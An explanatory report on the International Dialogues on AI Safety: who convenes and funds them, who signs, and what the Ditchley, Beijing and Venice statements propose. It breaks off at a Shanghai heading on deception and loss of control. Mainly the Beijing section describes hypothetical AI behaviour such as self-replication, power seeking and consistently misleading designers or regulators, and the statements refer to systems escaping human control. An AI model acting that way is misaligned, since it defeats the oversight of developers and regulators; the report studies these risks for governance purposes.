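# The International Dialogues on AI Safety: how they began, who runs them and who takes part

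## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and how did they begin?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of private meetings at which senior AI scientists and governance experts, mainly from China and the West, discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence. These are risks of catastrophe, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. Participants attend as individuals and do not speak for their governments. Each meeting has produced a short, non-binding consensus statement. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a US non-profit, runs the series.

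By June 2026 there had been five meetings, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026):

- IDAIS-Oxford: Ditchley Park, England, 18–20 October 2023
- IDAIS-Beijing: Beijing, 10–11 March 2024
- IDAIS-Venice: Venice, 5–8 September 2024
- IDAIS-Shanghai: Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025
- IDAIS-London: the Royal Society, London, 17–19 April 2026

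The dates for Beijing, Venice and Shanghai come from the organisers. Those for London come from a May 2026 Chinese-language notice by Tsinghua University, which is also involved in the series.

### Science diplomacy and the three tracks

IDAIS is an example of science diplomacy, which uses contact between scientists to improve relations or cooperation between states. An earlier example is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control from 1957.

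Diplomats also sort talks into "tracks" according to who takes part. In Track I talks, officials speak for their governments, as they did during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, when AI was a major topic, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82*. Track 1.5 talks mix private experts with officials who attend unofficially. IDAIS-Beijing came close to this on its second day, when, by the organisers' account, the scientists met senior Chinese officials. Track II talks take place between people who do not represent their governments, such as the first IDAIS meeting, which was made up largely of professors and researchers.

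The term Track II comes from work on conflict resolution. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for people who organise such events, adopt the original definition: "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations", meant to help resolve a conflict. Participants may have close contacts in government, so long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. Guest et al. admit that the fit with AI is imperfect, because the practitioners they draw on mostly had violent conflicts in mind.

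They also warn that "unofficial" means different things on the two sides. They expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which they describe as a quasi-government organisation and a leading developer of advanced models, with funding from the central and municipal governments. They saw no reason to exclude participants with such connections, but thought the connections might limit what Chinese participants could say and affect how others interpreted it.

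### The situation in autumn 2023

Concern about extreme AI risk had grown quickly that year. Guest and colleagues point to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, reports of strange behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and public statements organised by the non-profits Future of Life Institute and Center for AI Safety. Concern extended to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and notes that senior figures in China's AI community signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.

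The United States and China were among the leaders in building powerful AI, and relations between them were very strained. Guest and colleagues argued that this made a dialogue more valuable, because the two countries were unlikely to share safety information without deliberate effort. They also described a trap in which developers or officials in each country might hold back from safety measures because they expected the other country not to follow. That expectation might weaken if experts from both countries said publicly that they were worried. This is a good argument for publishing a joint statement as well as talking in private, though a statement works only if decision-makers take notice of it.

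Meanwhile the British government was preparing the first global AI Safety Summit, to be held on 1–2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the summit's purpose was "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems. China accepted an invitation and sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. The IDAIS scientists met less than two weeks before the summit began.

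### The meeting at Ditchley Park

The meeting took place in the name of four scientists, called its conveners. Two worked in China, one in Canada and one in the United States.

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal founded the AI institute Mila and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research introduced him to Chinese readers as one of the "three giants" of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI.

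Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) also holds the Turing Award. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. He has since taken on a more formal role in Chinese AI policy as one of the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

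Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which researches how to make AI systems provably beneficial. He holds an OBE, a British honour. He attended the meeting in England on the eve of a British summit.

Zhang Ya-Qin brought industry experience. He had been president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before becoming founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He is also a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

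The conveners' three partner organisations were CHAI, the Ditchley Foundation and FAR.AI, a US non-profit that does AI safety research. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, FAR.AI's staff wrote that it "organized and facilitated" the event. The partners were not fully separate, because FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had taken his doctorate at Berkeley under Russell, according to his biography in SCAI's *Adam GLEAVE* (2025).

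The Ditchley Foundation was a more surprising host. It says its mission is to renew democratic societies, states and alliances through frank conversation across divides. A meeting between Chinese and Western scientists fits the part about divides better than the part about alliances. In their handbook, published on the same day as the Ditchley statement, Guest and colleagues advised organisers to look for relatively neutral ground, and suggested Singapore or Switzerland. One of those colleagues, Fynn Heide, was also the press contact for the Ditchley meeting and later co-founded SAIF. Proximity to the summit may have mattered more than neutrality, but the organisers have not explained the choice.

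No public account appears to name the person who first proposed the dialogue. Tsinghua University says all four conveners "co-initiated" it. FAR.AI's staff wrote in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* that they developed the first meeting with Heide and Conor McGurk, SAIF's other co-founder. Both accounts can be true, since a young organiser may have taken the idea to the four scientists, or one of the scientists may have asked for help with it.

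The organisers gave three aims: to build a shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI, to inform talks between governments, and to lay the foundations for further cooperation against worst-case outcomes. FAR.AI's announcement said these outcomes include human extinction. The press release CHAI published, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), has almost the same sentence but without the mention of human extinction.

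Accounts of the first meeting disagree about when and where it happened. Tsinghua's institute and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, give the dates as 18–20 October 2023. FAR.AI's events page and the IDAIS website list the meeting under 31 October, but that is the day the statement came out. The meeting had already taken place by then, since CHAI's press release of 31 October places it "earlier this month".

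The first meeting was held at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Nathan Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* mistakenly places it at Bletchley Park, as others have. The two are easy to confuse because their names are alike and newspapers that week introduced the Chinese signatories as people attending the Bletchley summit.

According to Tsinghua's institute, more than 20 experts took part. Nineteen people signed the statement, so at least two participants did not, and neither Tsinghua nor the organisers said who they were or why they didn't sign. Four signatories gave Chinese affiliations: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of BAAI. The other fifteen worked in North America or Europe, and they included Gleave and Heide from the organising side. "Scientists from China and the West" is therefore accurate, but judging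 by the signatures, the two delegations were not equal in size.

### The Ditchley statement

The statement has six paragraphs, in English and Chinese. The signatories first warned that people could already easily bypass developers' safety filters, and that AI might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They added that future systems might escape human control altogether, and that even aligned systems, those that do what their designers intend, could destabilise or disempower existing institutions.

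From this they concluded, in the English version, that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version, which has the same nineteen signatories, makes a stronger claim, using 将 ("will") instead of "may". The difference may only be due to loose translation.

In their recommendations for governments and companies, the signatories called for an international process for coordinating on advanced AI and said the leading AI nations had a special responsibility to "rein in reckless competition". Most of the detail, however, concerns domestic rules.

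The signatories called on governments to require registration from anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, so that governments could see risks they currently could not. They set no threshold and proposed no way to measure capability. They extended the requirement to open-source copies and derivatives, which anyone can download and modify. This closes a gap but would make the rule much harder to enforce, because no regulator has a list of everyone who has downloaded a model. The signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents.

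Developers of frontier models should submit to independent third-party audits of their information security and the safety of their models. They should also give the authorities their risk assessments, their risk management policies, and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests and after release. Wrong predictions would show that a developer does not understand its own system, even if nothing harmful has happened yet.

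**Red lines and shutdown.** A red line is something an AI system must never do or be able to do, whoever builds it. The signatories wanted governments to define such lines and to make any system that crossed one subject to immediate termination, "including all copies". They did not name any red lines; those came five months later, in Beijing. They also wanted developers to show regulators that their systems would not cross the lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training too. The English version says developers should satisfy regulators of this, while the Chinese version says they must prove it to obtain regulators' approval (批准), which sounds more like a licence. Russell went further in the press release, saying that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

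The statement leaves open how a company could shut down "all copies" of a model once it has published the model's files. It can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall published files. The signatories of the London statement acknowledged this in 2026, when they described the release of such open-weight models as irreversible. Any protection has to come from checks before release, because a shutdown procedure would come too late.

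The signatories called on leading AI developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety. They asked government agencies to fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profits "in at least the same proportion". The English and Chinese versions both give one third (三分之一 in the Chinese) as the minimum, though some press reports gave the figure as 30 per cent.

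The one-third figure is the only number among the demands, and it makes the commitment look easier to check than it is, because the Ditchley signatories did not define safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company could reach a third largely by relabelling what it already does. A separate appeal on managing AI risks asked companies and public funders for the same share, but counted ethical use along with safety. In Venice in 2024, the IDAIS signatories instead proposed independent global funds for safety and verification research, which would grow until they equalled a third of AI research and development.

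None of this had legal force, although AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, labels its entry *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* (2023) "enacted". The next day at Bletchley Park, twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union promised much less. They agreed to identify AI risks of shared concern and to build their own policies in response. Their declaration contains no registration rule, shutdown procedure or required share of spending. It is unknown whether any delegation used the Ditchley text.

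Bengio was a more direct link. The countries at the summit commissioned a series of scientific reports on AI safety, and he became chair of the series, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). China's part in the summit had limits. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies to discuss safety testing, the subject closest to the audits that four scientists from Chinese institutions had just endorsed. China is not among the participants listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

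## Who organises and pays for the dialogues, and who takes part?

The conveners lend their names and reputations to the dialogues. The Safe AI Forum, which grew out of the Ditchley meeting, does the practical work.

### From FAR.AI project to independent charity

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk set up SAIF in late 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI. In a fiscal sponsorship, an established charity lends a new project its legal status, receives donations on the project's behalf and usually runs its payroll and accounts. The project can then start work before the tax authorities recognise it as a charity. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) says that FAR.AI always meant the arrangement to be temporary.

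FAR.AI dates the separation to the latter half of 2024 on one of its web pages, but its announcement of 1 May 2025 describes the process as just completed. Both dates can be right because, according to the announcement, the two teams began moving SAIF's activities across only after SAIF had obtained its own charitable status. On either date, Venice was the last meeting SAIF ran as part of FAR.AI, and Shanghai was the first after the split.

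The two founders came from different fields. Heide had studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI and, before that, had worked on Chinese data and technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies and two consultancies, according to FAR.AI's profile page *Fynn Heide*. McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta and worked as a consultant at Deloitte, according to FAR.AI's page *Conor McGurk*. Neither was a famous scientist or a senior diplomat, which helps explain why they needed better-known people to back the invitations. The staff keep up these relationships between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London dialogue, Heide took a delegation to Beijing to discuss AI safety with Andrew Yao and his colleagues, Tsinghua University reported.

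SAIF calls IDAIS its flagship programme, but it also researches AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops. It remains closely tied to FAR.AI. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, sits on SAIF's board "in a personal capacity" rather than as FAR.AI's representative. The distinction makes little practical difference, since FAR.AI expects the two teams to stay in close contact and Gleave has signed each of the first four consensus statements.

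### The local partners

SAIF has worked with a different partner at each meeting since Ditchley, and the partners' distance from government varies a great deal.

The partner in Beijing was the quasi-government Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The organisers do not name a partner in their account of the meeting, but BAAI's founding chairman Zhang HongJiang, chairman Huang Tiejun and director Wang Zhongyuan all signed the statement.

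The Berggruen Institute, a private think tank, was the partner for the Venice meeting. The institute's founder, the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen, owned the building where the meeting took place, according to a *New York Times* article reposted in Portside's *Sunday Science*. The institute's president, Dawn Nakagawa, took part and signed the meeting's statement.

The Shanghai dialogue had two partners. One was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that Yao heads and that bears his Chinese given name, which made him a host as well as a convener. The other was the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed laboratory that develops its own models. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, gives some idea of how close the laboratory is to the state. At the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the dialogue ended,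 the laboratory organised a plenary session jointly with a district government. At another session, an official of China's main economic planning agency cited the laboratory's thinking on safety as a leading domestic example.

For London, SAIF turned to a university body, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its director, Robert Trager, had signed the three previous statements.

Both meetings in China thus depended on institutions with strong ties to the state, while the Western partners were a country-house foundation, a think tank and a university. Such ties are hard to avoid, because most large AI research institutes in China have some public money or official role, and a foreign non-profit could hardly bring senior Chinese officials to a meeting on its own. SAIF's independence therefore does not extend to all the partners that help it hold meetings.

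### The money

The grants on public record come from two American funders. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists two grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, advised the foundation on its giving and recommended both grants as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Their stated purpose is SAIF's "work on AI policy", so some of the money may have gone to research or workshops rather than the dialogues.

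The second funder, the Packard Foundation, gave specifically for IDAIS. Its grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* (SAIF's legal name), lists twelve-month grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The 2025 grant came from the foundation's "special initiatives" and the 2026 grant from its programme on democracy, rights and governance.

The grants total $1,617,513, and Open Philanthropy recommended about 72 per cent of that amount. These figures do not show what a single meeting costs or how much the local partners contribute in rooms, meals and staff time.

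The organisers state on the IDAIS website that SAIF "does not receive funding from any corporate AI labs". The grants are consistent with this, since both funders are philanthropic foundations, but SAIF's own statement is the only evidence that none of its other funding comes from such labs. The statement covers only SAIF, not its partners, and the word "corporate" excludes BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which build advanced models but are not companies. It also does not cover donors' own investments. Anthropic named Moskovitz among the investors in its first large funding round in 2021.

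None of this suggests that a company has influenced a statement. The main weakness in the funding is that SAIF gets most of its known money on the recommendation of one adviser, Open Philanthropy, and has to keep its confidence. Open Philanthropy was already committed to the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so SAIF would find it harder to raise money for a dialogue that concluded the risk was small.

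### Who signs

The organisers have published the names of everyone who signed the first four statements. The Oxford statement has 19 names, Beijing's has 24, Venice's 31 and Shanghai's 32, which makes 106 signatures from 58 people. The table sorts them by the location of their institution and by their main role.

| | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
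| **All signatories** | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| Mainland China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| United States and Canada | 10 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Europe | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Singapore | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **By role** | | | | |
| Scientists outside companies | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Governance and policy experts | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Company executives and staff | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Current or former officials | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
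| SAIF and FAR.AI staff | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

A few of these placings are judgement calls. Four people are listed without an employer, and the table places them by nationality. Some others have two jobs, such as Tang Jie, who is a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI. The table counts him under companies.

The balance between China and the West has changed a lot since Ditchley. Signatories from China were a majority in Beijing. In Shanghai they were 15 out of 32, which is a majority excluding the four SAIF and FAR.AI staff, who are all listed as American in the table. The Chinese share falls when the meeting is in Europe, perhaps simply because of travel.

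The number of scientists has stayed at thirteen, so the lists of signatories have grown mainly through governance experts and the organisers' own staff. This mix suits statements that make increasingly detailed demands of governments. It also means that fewer than half of the signatories in Venice and Shanghai fit the organisers' usual description, "leading AI scientists".

Six people signed all four statements: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Gleave and Heide. Hadfield is the only one of them who is neither a convener of the first meeting nor an organiser. She is a legal scholar who has studied how to govern AI, first at the University of Toronto and then at Johns Hopkins University. Of the 58 signatories, 30 signed only once.

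Two Chinese governance figures, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, have signed every statement since the Beijing dialogue. Fu is a former diplomat and foreign ministry official, and the IDAIS website gives no title or employer for her. Xue is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua and directs the university's institute for international AI governance. Fu's inside knowledge of Chinese diplomacy and Xue's work on AI policy give them expertise that computer scientists generally lack.

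The best-known Western political figure is Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who signed only the Venice statement. The organisers say she joined on the second day, after the discussions on which it was based. Her signature is therefore better evidence of political support for the statement than of a role in drafting it.

Some signatories hold public posts. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, is an assistant chief executive at the Singapore government agency that regulates the media and promotes the digital industry. Lam Kwok-Yan, counted as a scientist in the table, signed in Beijing and Venice and runs Singapore's AI safety institute. Two of the Shanghai signatories came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank. Concordia AI says it plays an important role in safety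 evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting in China. They may all have signed as individuals, but readers in other governments will probably notice where they work.

### Company staff

SAIF may take no money from AI companies, but seven of their executives and employees have signed its statements, six of them from Chinese firms.

Zhipu AI has been the most visible. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in Beijing, and Tang signed in Venice. The only signatory from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was its head of research, Li Hang, who signed in Beijing. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, signed both statements issued in China, and the telecoms investor Edward Tian signed the Beijing one.

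Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic who also has a post at New York University, is the only signatory employed by a Western AI company. He signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and the organisers list him as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI.

As a chief executive, Zhang Peng can change what his company does, while Bowman, a member of technical staff, can mostly argue for change inside his. Judging by the signatures, the dialogues have reached top executives at a few Chinese companies but none at a leading Western one. The texts are non-binding, so even a chief executive's signature does not commit the company, and there is no public sign that any of these firms adopted a statement as policy.

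Company staff who sign the statements know what their models can do and which safety measures would be practical, and their support makes it harder for rivals to dismiss the statements as academic. But they also have an interest in rules that their employers can meet more easily than competitors can. The organisers have not explained how they handle such conflicts of interest.

### Who was in the room

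Signatories did not necessarily attend, and some people attended without signing. This matters most for Geoffrey Hinton, because the organisers often put his name first. He won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and spent a decade at Google.

Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing statement but not the Ditchley one. He probably did not attend the Beijing meeting in person, and may have joined by video or only signed the text. The organisers wrote that "during the event" he, Bengio and Yao worked with governance experts, which implies that he was there. But Concordia AI wrote that his trip to the World AI Conference in July 2025 "appears to be" his first visit to China, and Liang and Chen's *Geoffrey Hinton’s first China visit* calls it his first without qualification. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at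 WAIC 2025* (2025) describes it as his first visit to China to speak at a public event, which does not rule out an earlier trip for IDAIS-Beijing, a private meeting.

Hinton took part in the Venice dialogue remotely, the *New York Times* reported, but he was in Shanghai in person. On 24 July, while the dialogue was under way, he met the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Chen sits on the Politburo, the party's top leadership group of 24. Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who has not signed an IDAIS statement, were also there. The city described its guests as attending the World AI Conference and did not mention IDAIS, so this may not be one of the meetings with officials that the organisers describe. During the conference Hinton also met a vice-minister of science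 and technology.

For London, Tsinghua University names the four original conveners as participants. It does not mention Hinton, though that alone does not rule him out.

The organisers name Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent people who attended in Shanghai, but he is not on the list of signatories, the reverse of Hinton's case in Beijing. Two of his laboratory's researchers, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, are on the list. Leading a government-backed laboratory does not necessarily prevent someone from signing, since Huang and Wang held similar positions at BAAI and signed in Beijing.

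It is also uncertain whether Bengio attended the Shanghai dialogue. He signed the statement and spoke at the World AI Conference that followed, but the organisers do not name him among the attendees.

The organisers' records conflict in places. The IDAIS website lists the signatories under each statement, and it also has a short entry for most signatories showing which meetings' statements they signed. According to these entries, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song signed the Venice statement, but neither is on the Venice list. If the entries are right, the Venice statement had 33 signatories, and seven people, including Zhang, signed all four statements.

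The entries are not very reliable, though. McGurk's entry lists him as a signatory in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, but his name is only on the Venice list. He is also not among the nineteen Ditchley names that ITU published in its report. The table therefore follows the lists, which are the better guide. Zhang probably attended in Venice, since the organisers name him among the scientists who met there. For Song, the only evidence is the entry.

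Sources also differ on the number of Shanghai signatories. Pandaily reported 21 (Hinton and 20 other experts), while the organisers list 32. Some people may have signed after the meeting, or the reporter may have used a shorter list of prominent signatories.

### Who is missing

No employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft signed any of the first four statements. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had no signatories either, and Baidu's only link to the statements is Zhang Ya-Qin, its former president. Some of these companies may still have heard the proposals. The organisers say the scientists met Chinese chief executives in Beijing and senior executives of Chinese technology companies in Shanghai, but they do not name the executives.

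Google DeepMind is one of the missing Western companies, but its employees contributed to another international text on AI safety, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), as did Saad Siddiqui of SAIF. That document sets out research topics, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. An employee can endorse a research topic without asking a government to restrict their employer's products, whereas IDAIS signatories often ask for such restrictions.

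The range of countries is narrow too. Every signatory worked in China, Singapore, North America or Europe. None worked at an institution in Japan, South Korea, India, Russia, the Gulf states, Africa or Latin America. This is reasonable for a conversation mainly between China and the West, and a small group can talk more freely. But it fits less well with the demand for red lines that apply everywhere, because governments that had no part in drawing them up would also have to enforce them.

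## What happened in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai?

The three meetings after Ditchley followed much the same plan. Participants began with closed sessions on technical safety and governance, then agreed on a statement. They presented it to senior officials and company executives in China, and to policymakers and a former head of state in Venice. Most public information about the format comes from IDAIS's own web page on past dialogues, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

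The organisers publish each statement, but no minutes or drafts, and they do not say who declined to sign. They also have not explained how participants agree on the wording, for example whether everyone must accept every sentence. "Consensus" can therefore only mean agreement among the people who signed, and some participants at Ditchley did not sign.

The timetable suggests that someone brings a draft. In Beijing the scientists held discussions on the first day and presented their proposals to officials on the second. In Venice they again had one day of talks before presenting a text, this time about twice as long. Two or three dozen people could hardly write such documents from scratch overnight. Preparing a draft is normal in diplomacy, but whoever writes it has a lot of influence over what the scientists discuss. SAIF's policy staff may write it, though the organisers have not said so.

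### Beijing: five red lines

The second dialogue took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Ditchley signatories had asked governments to define red lines without proposing any. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing signatories proposed five:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must be unable to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.
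- Power seeking: no system should act "to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: a system must not be capable of carrying out attacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
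- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Three of the lines (replication, cyberattacks and deception) concern what a system can do. A developer would cross the cyberattack line by building a system capable of such attacks, even if nobody used it for one. A system would cross the power-seeking line only by acting. The deception line protects the tests for all the others, since a regulator learns little from a test that the system can fool.

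Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave a lot to judgement. The replication line requires human assistance as well as approval, so a laboratory could not satisfy it by having someone sign off a fully automated process. But the signatories did not say how much a person would have to contribute, which makes the line harder to apply. They called the list incomplete and promised to build on it at later dialogues.

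To enforce the lines, the Beijing signatories wanted governments to start registering models and training runs immediately. At Ditchley, the trigger for registration had been a model's capability. They added computing power as an alternative trigger. This is more practical because a regulator can find out how much computing power a training run will use before anyone knows what the model can do.

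National regulators would then adopt rules that met a global standard. International auditors would check those rules, and countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. This is the strongest penalty in the statement, but it would work best against small countries that depend on exports. The United States and China have large home markets and most of the leading developers, so it would affect them least.

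Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Developers already ran evaluations in 2024, but nobody knew how to prove mathematically that a large language model would never deceive its makers. The signatories also wanted more investment in automated testing and in red teaming, where testers try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour. They repeated the Ditchley demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety.

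The signatories opened by saying that coordination between scientists and governments during the Cold War had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", and that humanity needed to coordinate again. This precedent supports talking across a political divide, but it is less useful for working out how to enforce an agreement. Cold War arms control dealt largely with missiles and bombers that governments owned and the other side could count from satellites. Private companies build much of the most advanced AI, and a trained model is a set of files that is easy to copy and hide. The signatories took up this problem six months later in Venice, where verification became one of their three main proposals.

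On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The IDAIS website names none of them, but FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, names one executive, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, who did not sign the statement. Both accounts say that officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. This rests on the organisers' word, and they do not name the officials, so outsiders cannot ask the officials what they meant.

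There is a little more evidence of agreement among the scientists themselves. Silicon UK quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, as finding "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines. But Ord signed the statement, and people who disagreed with it had less reason to speak to the press.

### Venice: safety as a global public good

The organisers say the third dialogue took place at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives the dates as 6–8 September. Both sources describe a three-day event, so 5 September was probably the day people arrived. FAR.AI wrote that the meeting focused on ways to enforce the Beijing red lines.

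The resulting text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), takes its central idea from economics. A public good is something that people can benefit from without paying, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting is a local example and the eradication of smallpox a global one. A method that kept advanced AI under human control would likewise protect countries that had spent nothing on it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others, and too little gets done. The signatories asked states to treat AI safety as a separate area for cooperation, even while competing to build more capable systems.

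The idea was not entirely new. In the Chinese version of the Ditchley statement, reprinted by Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, the signatories had already called AI safety a common interest of the whole world (全球的共同利益) that deserved public and private money. A similar phrase in Chinese diplomacy has a different meaning. When Premier Li Qiang stressed in July 2025 that AI should be an international public good, as Concordia AI reported, he was speaking about the technology itself and China's support for building capacity in poorer countries.

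The signatories made three proposals:

- Emergency preparedness agreements and institutions. National AI safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response. An international body would bring the authorities together.
- A safety assurance framework. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before deploying it, if its capabilities exceeded a set threshold.
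- Independent research on safety and verification. This would give states ways to check what developers, and eventually other states, claimed about their AI systems.

### How the Venice proposals would work

Suppose a company is training a model with a good knowledge of biology and has registered it with the national authority. Governments and scientists have agreed on an early-warning threshold for biological weapons, set below the red line to leave time to act. While the model stays under the threshold, the company only has to do limited testing. Then a routine test shows that the model can guide beginners through a laboratory procedure they previously couldn't complete, which puts it over the threshold.

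The company discloses the result to the authority and prepares a safety case, a type of argument that engineers also use for nuclear plants and oil platforms. The Venice signatories defined it as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. They considered testing too coarse a measure, so further test results would not be enough. The company might estimate how often its safeguards would fail against a determined attacker, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. It would also describe who is accountable for safety and whether staff have an incentive to speak up.

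The national authority requires an independent audit, and the auditors get access to the company's staff, systems and records. The authority may also forbid further training or release until outside experts approve the safety case. The signatories wrote only that states "could" require such approval, so in some countries the company might continue training during the review.

If the company releases the model, it must keep monitoring it. Automated checks test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down if someone uses it in a setting the case did not cover. If users then find a way around the safeguards, the company reports the incident, and the authority follows its contingency plan and alerts its counterparts abroad.

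In this example, the international body's job is to make sure that the country has a working system of registration, disclosure and tripwires. It does not deal directly with the company. If the national authority ignored the threshold, other countries could restrict its country's access to their markets. In time they might also use audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips to confirm for themselves that the company's safeguards were in place, without learning its secrets. Researchers still had to develop many of these methods, so the signatories wanted to fund that work.

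The safety case is the weak point. The signatories wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist, so a company whose model passed the threshold might be unable to supply the "high-confidence" analysis they demanded. They did not say whether an authority should then block the model, perhaps for years, or accept a weaker analysis.

The threshold has both Chinese and Western precedents. Two months earlier, at the World AI Conference, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory had suggested "yellow lines" that would give warning before a red line, according to Concordia AI. Two of his researchers signed the statement in Venice. The signatories also wanted to build on "responsible scaling policies", voluntary promises by companies to strengthen safeguards as their models become more capable.

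In AGORA's copy of the English text, they called for research funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, but did not repeat the one-third figure from Beijing. A newer suggestion was that AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public interest, as doctors and lawyers do.

Futurism, a technology news site, objected that the signatories explained at length what should be done but were "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might come about. It also noted that they did not say whether the new institutions would belong to the United Nations. The first criticism is fair of the Venice text alone, but the signatories were building on the Beijing list, which names particular dangers. The second matters more, because the United States and China might well disagree about where to place such a body.

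On the second day a group of policymakers joined the scientists, who presented the statement and discussed how to put it into practice. The organisers name only one of the policymakers, Mary Robinson. The published statement is dated 8 September, the last day of the meeting, so the scientists may have revised it after hearing the policymakers' views.

### Shanghai: deception and loss of control

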